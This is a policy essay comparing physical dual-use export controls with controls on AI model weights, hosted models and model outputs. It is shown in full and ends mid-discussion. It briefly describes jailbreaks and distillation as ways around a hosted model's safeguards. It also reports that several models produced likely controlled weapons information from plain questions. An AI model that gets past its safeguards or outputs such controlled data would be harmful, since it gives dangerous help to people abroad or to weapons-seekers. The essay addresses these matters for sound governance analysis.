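# Why controls on information goods differ from controls on physical dual-use goods

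## What physical controls rely on and how AI models differ

A dual-use good has both legitimate uses and uses that cause serious harm. Chemicals, pathogens and nuclear materials are examples, and governments have spent decades building controls on them, such as export licences, inspections and registers of who holds what and where. AI models are dual-use too, since a model that helps a virologist read the literature may also help someone who wants to make a weapon. Policymakers who worry about this tend to turn to the kinds of controls they already use. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a policy analysis from the US government's telecommunications agency, lists export controls and licensing among the ways to restrict advanced models.

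Those tools were developed for physical objects. An AI model is an information good, meaning its value lies in a pattern of data, so a copy is as good as the original. To show how much this matters, we can follow the older controls as they apply to one ordinary item and identify which fact about it makes each control possible.

### A drum of thiodiglycol

Textile dyers use thiodiglycol, which is also an ingredient of mustard gas. It is a precursor, which Tucker (2008) describes in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors* as an intermediate with legitimate industrial applications that a state can also convert into a chemical weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and sorts the chemicals used to make them into three schedules by risk. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, which covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and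 that industry does not make in large commercial quantities for lawful purposes (Rautenbach and Kumar, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). The schedules rarely change, and members first amended them in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

Goods produced in small quantities have few makers, which gives officials a place to start. In 1988, while poison gas was being used in the Iran–Iraq war, customs agents in Baltimore looked for Maryland companies that made thiodiglycol. They found only one factory to watch, Alcolac International's, so a single regional office could do the job. The agents put the company's exports on watch, as the Los Angeles Times recounted in *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient*.

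The drum also has a location. Today any site that produces, processes or consumes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol in a year must declare itself, and the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the declaration to give the address and the specific building. Under the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), Britain also collects the names and addresses of domestic suppliers and customers, so officials can follow the chemical from one address to the next.

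Then there is quantity. Above ten tonnes a year, a site becomes liable to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body in The Hague that administers the treaty. Inspectors walk through the plants and warehouses, may watch staff take stock, and occasionally ask for samples. The heart of the visit is arithmetic. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), inspectors work out a mass balance from production records, invoices and delivery notes. In its simplest form:

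opening stock + production + purchases − consumption − sales − losses = expected closing stock

Material accountancy detects diversion by comparing measured stocks and flows with the records. Diversion is the passing of a controlled good from an authorised holder or use to an unauthorised one. If a warehouse holds less of a chemical than it should according to its records, some of the chemical has gone somewhere the records do not show. Inspectors visit British Schedule 2 sites only every three or four years on average, but a shortfall from two years ago still shows in the balance, provided that nobody has falsified the records.

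When the drum leaves the country, it is subject to an export control, a rule that requires government permission to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. The American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons*, requires a licence to send listed precursors anywhere outside the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their control lists. Officials weigh the stated end use, the risk of diversion and whether the buyer can store the goods securely. Afterwards, the treaty body compares the exporting country's declared exports with the importing country's declared imports. Rautenbach and Kumar point out that many mismatches are innocent, such as when a clerk confuses units or a ship sails in December and docks in January.

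All of this takes time, and officials can use the delay. On April 19, 1988, Alcolac delivered 120 tons of thiodiglycol to the port of Baltimore in 430 drums, with papers for Singapore but without the special licence that Singapore required. Customs let the barge go on to Norfolk, Virginia, where agents siphoned out the chemical at night and refilled the drums with water. The cargo reached Singapore on May 19, changed ships, and arrived in Karachi on June 4. On June 28 Baltimore learned by telex that all 430 drums were on a ship bound for Iran. Because the swap had removed the danger before the cargo left the United States, investigators could spend those seventy days watching the shipment and gathering evidence against the middlemen.

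Finally, using the good destroys it. The treaty defines consumption as conversion into another chemical. Once a dye works has consumed its thiodiglycol, it has none left to divert, and a weapons programme that runs out must buy more. The 120 tons were the third shipment that the same middleman had arranged with Alcolac, out of 210 tons in all, and each new order gave customs another chance to intercept the chemical.

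None of this makes physical controls reliable. Investigators believed that 90 tons of Alcolac's thiodiglycol reached Iran and more than 500 tons reached Iraq, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient*. Tucker, writing twenty years later, found that trafficking had continued despite much better export controls. The treaty also deliberately leaves small quantities uncovered, and about four drums the size of Alcolac's fall below the threshold for declaring a site. But investigators could estimate how many tons had been diverted and how much mustard gas they would make, and each ton could be used only once.

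### A model, from training to use

An AI model begins with a process that looks just as physical. A developer assembles data and compute (the chips and processing time used to train or run a model) and adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

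Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (the plan for combining those numbers) and enough computing power can run the model. A trillion weights at one byte each would make a one-terabyte file, which fits on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop. The file could be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under fifteen minutes, whereas Alcolac's drums took seventy days to get from Baltimore to a ship bound for Iran.

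The developer can choose to publish the file, which makes the model open-weight (anyone may download its weights). People can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further) for their own purposes. The developer receives no notice of what they do and has no technical means of stopping them.

A developer can also keep the weights and sell use of the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so users receive outputs but never the weights. A user types a question, or a program sends one through an application programming interface (API). The provider's chips then run the model, a step called inference, and return the answer. Hosting makes structured access possible, which means letting people use a model under the provider's conditions without giving them the weights. According to NTIA, a structured access regime determines who may perform which tasks,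 such as running the model, fine-tuning it or building it into another product.

NTIA also describes staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step as it learns about the risks. One commenter the agency cites would have developers publish the weights last, after a period of secured access without substantial harm. The order matters because a provider can publish a hosted model's weights later, but cannot return to hosted-only access once others have downloaded them.

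Hosting does not fully control what users can get from a model, even if the weights never leave the provider. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives an answer the provider meant to refuse. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and someone who collects enough outputs can reproduce some of the original model's abilities.

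### Nonrivalry, excludability and the cost of a copy

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is nonrival if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A drum of thiodiglycol is rival, because a weapon-maker cannot use what a dyer has already used, and excludable, because its owner can lock it in a warehouse. Model weights are nonrival, because a thousand people can each hold the complete set.

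Excludability is the harder question. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, class trained weights as "excludable until leaked". The label is their own and isn't based on measurement, but the reasoning is sound. An owner of weights excludes people by keeping the file secret and secure. Once one outsider has a copy, every other outsider can copy from that one. Courts may still keep a law-abiding company from using stolen weights, but they are unlikely to stop the people weapons controls are most concerned with.

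Varian observes in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* that a fixed cost followed by zero marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) is the baseline case for information goods but rare for physical products, because nearly every factory runs into a capacity limit. Digital copies are "indistinguishable from the originals", as *Bundling Information Goods* puts it, and cost almost nothing to make and distribute. A developer pays the whole cost of training to produce the first copy of a model's weights, and each further copy costs only a little storage and bandwidth.

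A low cost per extra unit does not by itself defeat a control. Varian's example of a physical good with this cost structure is the computer chip, which costs a few dollars to make once a factory has been built for several billion. But only the factory's owner can make chips at that cost. Anyone who holds a model's weights, including a thief, can copy them as easily as the developer can, so a control on weights cannot rely on there being only a few makers.

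A developer has a commercial reason to guard against that. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, contains a simple condition for when a supplier of hosted AI will train a model at all. *The Reverse Big Push* has the supplier pay a one-time training cost *F*, then sell usage at a price *p* when each unit costs *c* to provide. With *U* for expected lifetime usage, discounted to present value, training pays if

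(*p* − *c*) × *U* ≥ *F*

A leak could reduce the left-hand side, because rivals who did not pay *F* can sell the same model at a price close to *c*. In this case, protecting profit also protects the public. The two goals do not always align, however. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the value of weights lies almost entirely in combining them with compute, data and expertise, which is why some companies give the weights away and earn their money elsewhere.

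The *c* in that condition needs care because free copying does not make AI free to use. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates the fixed cost of developing a model from the recurring cost of running and maintaining it, and warns that the evidence does not support a zero marginal cost of use. Every answer occupies a chip for a while. *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a related point about cloud computing, where the available processors limit how much can run at once. Weights are therefore nonrival, but the compute to run them is rival, physically located and countable, so someone who steals a large model still needs somewhere to run it.

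### Five differences, and two kinds of control

Set beside the drum, a model differs in five ways that matter for control.

1. Copying is practically costless, so anyone who holds the weights can create another complete set and the number of holders has no natural ceiling.
2. Leakage is irreversible, because nobody can recall a leaked file or confirm that every copy is gone.
3. There is no inventory to check, since a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place and no count comes up short.
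4. Capability reaches people through outputs, so a user can obtain the dangerous help without ever receiving the weights.
5. Access is remote and global, so that help can reach any country with an internet connection and no shipment crosses a border.

Copying, leakage and the missing inventory are problems that arise from possession of the weights, while outputs and remote access are problems that arise from use of a hosted model. Conflating the two causes much of the confusion in arguments about controlling AI. Someone who has the weights can keep them permanently, and nobody can enforce conditions on that possession by technical means. A hosted model is used one request at a time, and the provider can log a request, refuse it or close the account. The water substitution at Norfolk worked because customs had the drums before the buyer did. A provider similarly controls each answer before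 the user receives it, but nobody has that control over a file that has already leaked.

Securing a model's weights and controlling use of the hosted model are therefore separate problems, and a measure can fully solve one while doing nothing about the other. Perfect security around the weights does not stop a paying customer from asking a hosted model for help with a weapon, and careful customer screening has no effect on someone who has the weights on a private machine. A hosted model needs both kinds of protection, while the developer of an open-weight model has given up both.

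US export controls also cover transfers that involve no physical shipment. A deemed export, for example, is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. CSIS notes that the US government draws no legal distinction between tangible and intangible transfers of controlled technology. Enforcement does differ, because border officers can inspect a shipment of microelectronics but cannot inspect an intangible export in the same way. The table lists the physical property that each control task relies on.

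| Control task | Practice with thiodiglycol | Physical property it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Define the item | List the chemical and set a threshold in tonnes | Fixed composition and measurable quantity |
| License exports | Approve a destination before shipment | A slow, visible crossing of a border |
| Audit holders | Compare stocks with records | Removal leaves a shortfall |
| Stop and repair leaks | Intercept the drums or swap their contents | Each drum is in one place at a time |
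| Control use | Check the buyer and the stated end use | The user must receive the good, and use consumes it |
| Control inputs | Watch the few makers of a weapon's ingredients | Scarcity |
| Decide how long to keep the control | Revise the schedules rarely | The danger of the item, and the difficulty of making it, change slowly |

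## Choosing among nuclear, chemical, biological and encryption precedents

Chemical weapons precursors are only one possible precedent for AI, and the choice of precedent affects which policies seem sensible. A policymaker who compares an AI model to enriched uranium will want an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. One who sees it as closer to encryption software will expect any control to fail and to cost domestic firms sales.

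In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. In Vermeer's view, the right choice of precedent depends on facts about AI that could still change. A broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that threatens serious harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that officials can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but accessible, Vermeer suggests genetic engineering as a model and advises caution about the encryption model.

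Training an AI model can require a large data centre that few companies could afford. Within a year or two, its developer may publish the weights, and strangers can then run the same model on rented chips. Some of the disagreement over the nuclear precedent arises because writers have different stages in mind.

### The nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some industry leaders also favor the comparison. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as an example for AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on that scale. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes these positions and argues against them.

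The technical case for the nuclear analogy rests on enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and raising that share takes large amounts of specialised equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens AI training to enrichment because chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to produce and a government could regulate them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are sceptical of the analogy overall but accept this part of it. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, think chips may even be easier to control. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control, while some steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company.

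Nuclear weapons have also spread to fewer countries than people once expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired it, including South Africa, which gave it up.

AI Frontiers and Klyman and Piliero object that AI is far more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in nearly every sector. Many private firms also develop AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable models built in 2023, 51 by companies and two by governments. A control on AI would therefore burden far more legitimate activity than a control on plutonium does, and it would have to work through companies with commercial reasons to resist it.

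AI Frontiers also denies that AI has any input as excludable as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, other countries can learn to make such chips, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. They expect developers with less computing power to gain the same capabilities over time, and suggest that controls on compute may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does. AI Frontiers grants that export controls provide a window of time. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, and disagree mainly about whether a temporary delay justifies an institution as heavy as the IAEA.

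Another objection is that nuclear weapons have a binary value, since even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises continuously with performance. This is a good argument about rivalry between states, where a model counts for less once a rival has a better one, but it is weaker for misuse. Real help from a model in making a weapon is just as dangerous after better models come out.

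The hardest objection to the nuclear analogy, which Sastry and colleagues also raise, is that model weights can be published. Bomb designs are information too, and as easy to copy as any file, but a design alone has often not been enough to produce a bomb. Published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the training run, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Nothing in the nuclear record corresponds to this. The analogy is useful during training and for as long as the weights stay secret, but it offers little help after that.

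Hatz replies to the critics that comparing different technologies can still be useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not justify the proposal for an IAEA for AI. Some of the political lessons do apply to AI. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, and one study that Hatz reviews attributes the refusal to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance. A treaty that froze today's ranking of AI powers would raise the same suspicion. Its negotiators might also lack the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, pointed out that nuclear negotiators had seen clear demonstrations of the danger, whereas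 some AI risks were still speculative.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two scales

Klyman and Piliero credit part of the success of nuclear controls to a sharp line between civil and military programmes, which AI lacks. The historical evidence for that line is thin. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and a 1963 US intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as scarcely distinguishable from a peaceful programme. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) quote that estimate in *Dual Use Deception* and offer a different explanation of why nuclear inspections were still possible.

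In their theory, an arms control agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but a state will refuse inspections that would also reveal its other secrets. Two features of a technology determine how severe this trade-off is.

- *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical properties, how far the military and civilian development paths overlap, how states deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. When distinguishability is low, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections.
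- *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing sees a great deal else.

Agreements face the fewest obstacles when a technology has few uses and its military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones. If the two are easy to distinguish but the technology is widely used, states can rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors go. If they are hard to distinguish but the technology has few uses, as with nuclear technology, states can tolerate intrusive inspections because the inspectors learn little about anything else. Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining combination, hard to distinguish and widely used, the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections but cannot accept them.

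Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. Rockets are the clearest example. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space launchers shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were kept in silos, unlike space rockets. The Americans then dropped the demand, and the two sides agreed on limits. By contrast, as satellites took on more military and commercial work during the 1970s and 1980s, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Politics also changed over the same years, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

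| Item | Telling military from civilian use | Integration | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Hard | Low | States accept intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals | Hard | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Inspections with protection for trade secrets |
| Pathogens and modern biotechnology | Hard | High | A weapons ban with weak verification |
| AI models | Hard | Rising towards high in both | No comparable agreement |

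The middle rows show how much judgement the coding involves. Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical and biological weapons in similar terms, as weapons used by specialised military units but related to civilian technologies found throughout the economy. Yet they class chemicals as niche and biotechnology since 1953 as integrated. Causes outside the theory may partly explain why the chemical and biological weapons treaties differ.

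The AI row is a forecast, because Vaynman and Volpe's data cover weapons and their delivery vehicles and deliberately leave out enabling technologies such as microprocessors and cryptography. They reason that any sign of a military purpose would lie deep inside an AI system's code, and that states would not let rivals look there. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same theory and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) adds that distinguishability can vary a good deal between stages of development, so a single score for "AI" may hide stages at which an agreement would be easier to check.

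Since limits on the technology look difficult, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead. Klyman and Piliero agree, and point to the 2015 pledge in which Presidents Obama and Xi renounced hacking to steal intellectual property. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that, under this approach, states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for commercial espionage, but it would be a poor way to handle help with a pandemic weapon, especially when the user is a terrorist who made no pledge.

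The dead zone is a problem for agreements between rivals, however. A government can inspect a developer on its own territory without showing a foreign power anything, so the theory is a weak argument against domestic licensing.

### Pathogens as the middle case

Like a drum of the chemical thiodiglycol, a sample of a virus or bacterium is a physical object that can be stored at a known address and intercepted in a parcel. But a pathogen can also reproduce. Someone who takes a trace from a laboratory may be able to grow a new stock, while the original stock looks untouched. American rules on dangerous biological agents therefore exempt small quantities of listed toxins, which cannot multiply, but set no such minimum for live microbes. Much of the control instead applies to people and places, through laboratory registration, staff vetting and containment standards.

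Scientists can also publish a pathogen's genome. In 2002 researchers in New York reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence. For some viruses, then, locking up every sample would no longer be enough, because the information is available separately. Making a virus this way still requires a laboratory, materials and considerable skill, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request.

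Publishing a pathogen's genome gives a reader more of what they need than publishing a bomb design, but less than publishing a model's weights. Someone with a bomb design still lacks the fissile material, which is the hardest part to get. A skilled virologist can do more with a published genome but still has to do the physical work. Published weights are the finished model, and a user needs only a computer powerful enough to run it. That user might still need laboratory skills to do harm with the model's advice, so the biological controls keep some of their value even after the weights become public.

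Biology also offers a precedent for early review. Klyman and Piliero propose that companies assess advanced models in secure facilities before deployment, under standards like those for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The comparison fits because both pathogens and models have to be reviewed before many copies exist. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent for enforcement because it has no international inspectorate.

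### Encryption code in print and on disk

Encryption is the closest precedent in one sense, because the US government tried to control software itself. In the early 1990s it listed cryptographic software as a munition, alongside tanks and military body armour, and exporters needed permission from the State Department.

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in its final part. The department replied that the book was outside its control. A week later Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article". It reasoned that the disk held each program in a separate file, which a user could easily turn into working software. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost, and sued.

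In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the classification and that regulating the disk did not violate Karn's constitutional rights. The distinction between paper and disk had some practical basis, because retyping or scanning printed code takes time and introduces errors. But only one person has to do this work before everyone else can copy the result. In 1997 volunteers in Europe released an international version of PGP, an email encryption program, by scanning its source code from books that had been legally exported from the United States.

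Other judges disagreed with Richey. In December 1996 Patel (1996) held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the licensing rules for encryption were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department that month, and Patel later found the new rules unconstitutional too, because they treated encryption differently from other software. In July 1998 a judge in Ohio expressly rejected Patel's reasoning, as Karn's lawyers at Venable (1998) told the court. The Supreme Court never settled the matter. In January 2000 the Commerce Department removed most of the restrictions, allowing companies to export mass-market encryption after a review and people to post public source code if they notified the government.

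The controls held for a time against large companies. American firms sold deliberately weakened products abroad for much of the 1990s because they had export business to lose. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in about eight days. Critics quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, said the policy "created a double standard that left innocent Internet users abroad less secure". CEPA's article presents the episode as a warning about export controls on AI models. The warning is fair for controls that weaken a protective product millions of people need, but it applies less clearly to controls that withhold one dangerous capability few people have a good reason to use.

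### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The next attempt was the multilateral Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996. Its members agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods that each should subject to export controls. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the arrangement is voluntary and has no formal powers of inspection or enforcement, so each government writes and applies its own rules.

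In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control systems for creating, operating or delivering "intrusion software", and technology for developing it. Such software gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. The members wanted to restrict companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments, but security researchers use much of the same technology to find and fix flaws. Under a broad reading of the text, a researcher could need a licence before telling a foreign software company about a flaw in its product.

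When the US Commerce Department proposed a broad version in May 2015, many security firms and researchers objected. The department withdrew the proposal, and American officials returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

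Licensing gave governments some power over known sellers. Italy, for example, revoked the general export licence of the surveillance company Hacking Team in 2016. But a hacker had already broken into the company and published its internal files, including source code, and criminals soon began exploiting flaws described in them. Italy could still restrict the company's sales, but not the spread or use of the published files.

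*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin, Clark et al., 2018) cites Wassenaar's treatment of cryptography and network security tools as a precautionary lesson about poor regulation. Much of the trouble with the controls on intrusion tools came from the definition. Attackers and defenders exchange the same information, and the first draft did not distinguish between them. The 2017 exemptions were based instead on the purpose of an exchange, a criterion that is harder for officials to verify but interferes less with defence.

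### The H5N1 papers

The third dispute concerned scientific papers. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted studies of how H5N1 bird influenza might become able to spread between mammals. That December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. The journals waited while governments looked for a workable way to give the full text only to scientists who needed it, but nobody found one. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and supported publication.

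The Dutch government then insisted on an export licence. European Union rules cover technology connected with listed pathogens, and officials argued that sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, was an export. Fouchier applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April, and the paper appeared in June, some weeks after *Nature* had published Kawaoka's.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court because the rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that neither exemption applied. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

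The details of the Dutch paper stayed out of print for about six months after the board's request. That was possible because only a few people had the text and two journals cooperated. The licence came late and added little to the delay, but it showed that the government would treat a manuscript as an export. Once the papers were published, neither the board nor the Dutch government had any practical way to restrict them.

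### Published and unpublished information

In these cases, governments could influence a browser company, a surveillance firm or a journal while it still held the information, but lost nearly all influence over copies once these were public. Vermeer similarly argues that controls on nonphysical assets, such as classified information and intellectual property, are important but often not sufficient, and that successful regimes rely mainly on physical assets.

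Secrecy can also fail. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, despite extraordinary security. A developer who doesn't publish an AI model's weights may keep them from ordinary criminals but still lose them to a determined state.

Secrecy does not stop an outsider from producing the same thing independently. This weakened the American encryption controls from the start, because foreign mathematicians could write good encryption themselves. Few outsiders could afford to train a leading model, so keeping its weights secret should delay them longer than keeping an algorithm secret did, though how much longer is uncertain. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to DeepSeek R1, a capable open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American restrictions on chips.

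Gomes argues from such cases that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and unapproved tools, where oversight is weaker. He would instead govern openness through safeguards built into hardware and an international body like the IAEA. His evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people work around restrictions on things they want for ordinary purposes, but not that they could work around a developer's decision never to release a particular model, since there would be no public copy to use.

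The timing of a control therefore matters more than whether it applies to information. A government can give orders to a company that still holds the only copies. The United States did this in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two hosted models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* covers the episode.

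## Defining the controlled item and what counts as an export

Before anyone can obey an export control, a government has to define the controlled item and what counts as exporting it. Both definitions are easy for a drum of thiodiglycol. The control list names the chemical, and the export happens when the drum leaves the country. Neither definition was clear when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two hosted models. The item could have been the file of weights, the answers the models produced, or the use of the models as a service. Lawyers were still arguing over the question when the department withdrew the order eighteen days later.

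### Technical parameters and the tests for software and technology

Most entries on a control list describe an item by its measurable properties. The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list, for example, covers certain computer-controlled lathes only if they can return to the same position to within 0.9 micrometres. An exporter can find a lathe's repeatability in the manufacturer's specification, and an official who doubts the figure can have the machine tested.

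Control lists also cover software and technology that go with a listed item. AI models could count as either, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The Wassenaar members define technology as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product, and they list "models" as one of its forms, along with blueprints and formulae. That word does little to settle whether AI models are covered, because it was in use before anyone had today's AI models in mind. It has been in the American definition since at least 1996, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

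Two tests keep these categories from covering almost everything an engineer knows.

- *Specially designed.* Software falls under control if a list names it, or if someone specially designed or modified it to develop, produce or use a listed item.
- *Required.* Technology falls under control only if it is required for reaching the performance that put the item on the list. The American regulations narrow this to the part of the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for that performance.

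For the lathe, a method for correcting tiny errors in the machine's movement would probably pass the second test. A textbook on cutting metal would not, even though nobody could build the lathe without knowing what the textbook teaches.

SIPRI suggests applying these tests at each stage of building an AI model. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would seldom count as required, even when the finished model does. The intended use becomes clearer as people select and label the training data, and clearer still once the model is trained. If a missile manufacturer trains a model on its own labelled radar images, an official should be able to classify the model easily. A general-purpose model is much harder to classify, because its developer did not design it for any listed item and it is not peculiarly responsible for the performance of one, even if it could help with hundreds.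 The tests therefore work best on narrow models, but much of the concern about advanced models comes from how many things they can do.

Governments also have catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These work reasonably well when an exporter has a few customers and can ask each of them what the goods are for. A company that sells access to a model may have millions of customers and little reliable information about most of them.

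Finally, most regimes exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, because requiring a license for something anyone can read would burden people who follow the law without stopping anyone else. A developer can therefore generally take a model's weights outside the control by publishing them, whereas a manufacturer cannot take a lathe off a control list by selling it widely. The most widely available weights are then the least regulated, which makes sense once they are public but gives developers no reason to hesitate before publishing them.

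### Weights and the short life of ECCN 4E091

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to define model weights the way control lists define physical goods such as lathes. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips, also added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list. The entry covered the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It excluded open-weight models, and the department said it would also not control any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

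A count of training operations is a weaker parameter than a lathe's precision. It describes how a developer made the file and can't be worked out from the file, so an official would have to rely on the developer's records. The count also measures effort, not danger, so a developer with a better training method can get the same abilities from fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Regulators can't list a model by its exact contents, as they list a chemical by its formula, because a little fine-tuning changes those contents and may leave the dangerous ability in place.

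Model weights are the candidate that fits export law best. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers them the technology itself. A control on weights would apply when a company sends the file to a foreign data centre and, through the deemed-export rule, when a foreign employee in California opens it. The staff shut out by that rule may include the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government, and Rozenshtein expects that over time the restriction would make recruiting abroad very difficult.

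A control on weights misses most users, because someone in another country can use a hosted model without receiving its weights. It also misses open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes this gap to the practical impossibility of containing such models after publication.

The entry was never really tested in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. In June 2026, both Mayer Brown and Reddie still described the weights control as unenforced, which does not mean it had been repealed. The Commerce Department decided to restrict a particular model that month, after it had set aside the only definition of a controlled model it had ever written.

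### Outputs as controlled technical data

Someone abroad can benefit from a model without having its weights, so another approach is to treat the model's output as the export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American law already allows this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use technology. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technical data. Both sets of regulations define controlled information by its content, so a schematic for a missile guidance system has the same legal status whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it.

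Researchers at the Law Reform Institute and an expert who used to analyse control classifications for the State Department tested whether models can produce controlled information. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and an expert's opinion that something is probably controlled is not an official ruling. Still, the result shows that the legal question is not hypothetical.

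If a model's answer is an export, the exporter under the EAR is the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of it. Just Security concludes that for a hosted model this is the company that runs it, since the user is the recipient. Civil liability under export law is strict, meaning the government doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness, so the company could be liable even if a user jailbroke the model.

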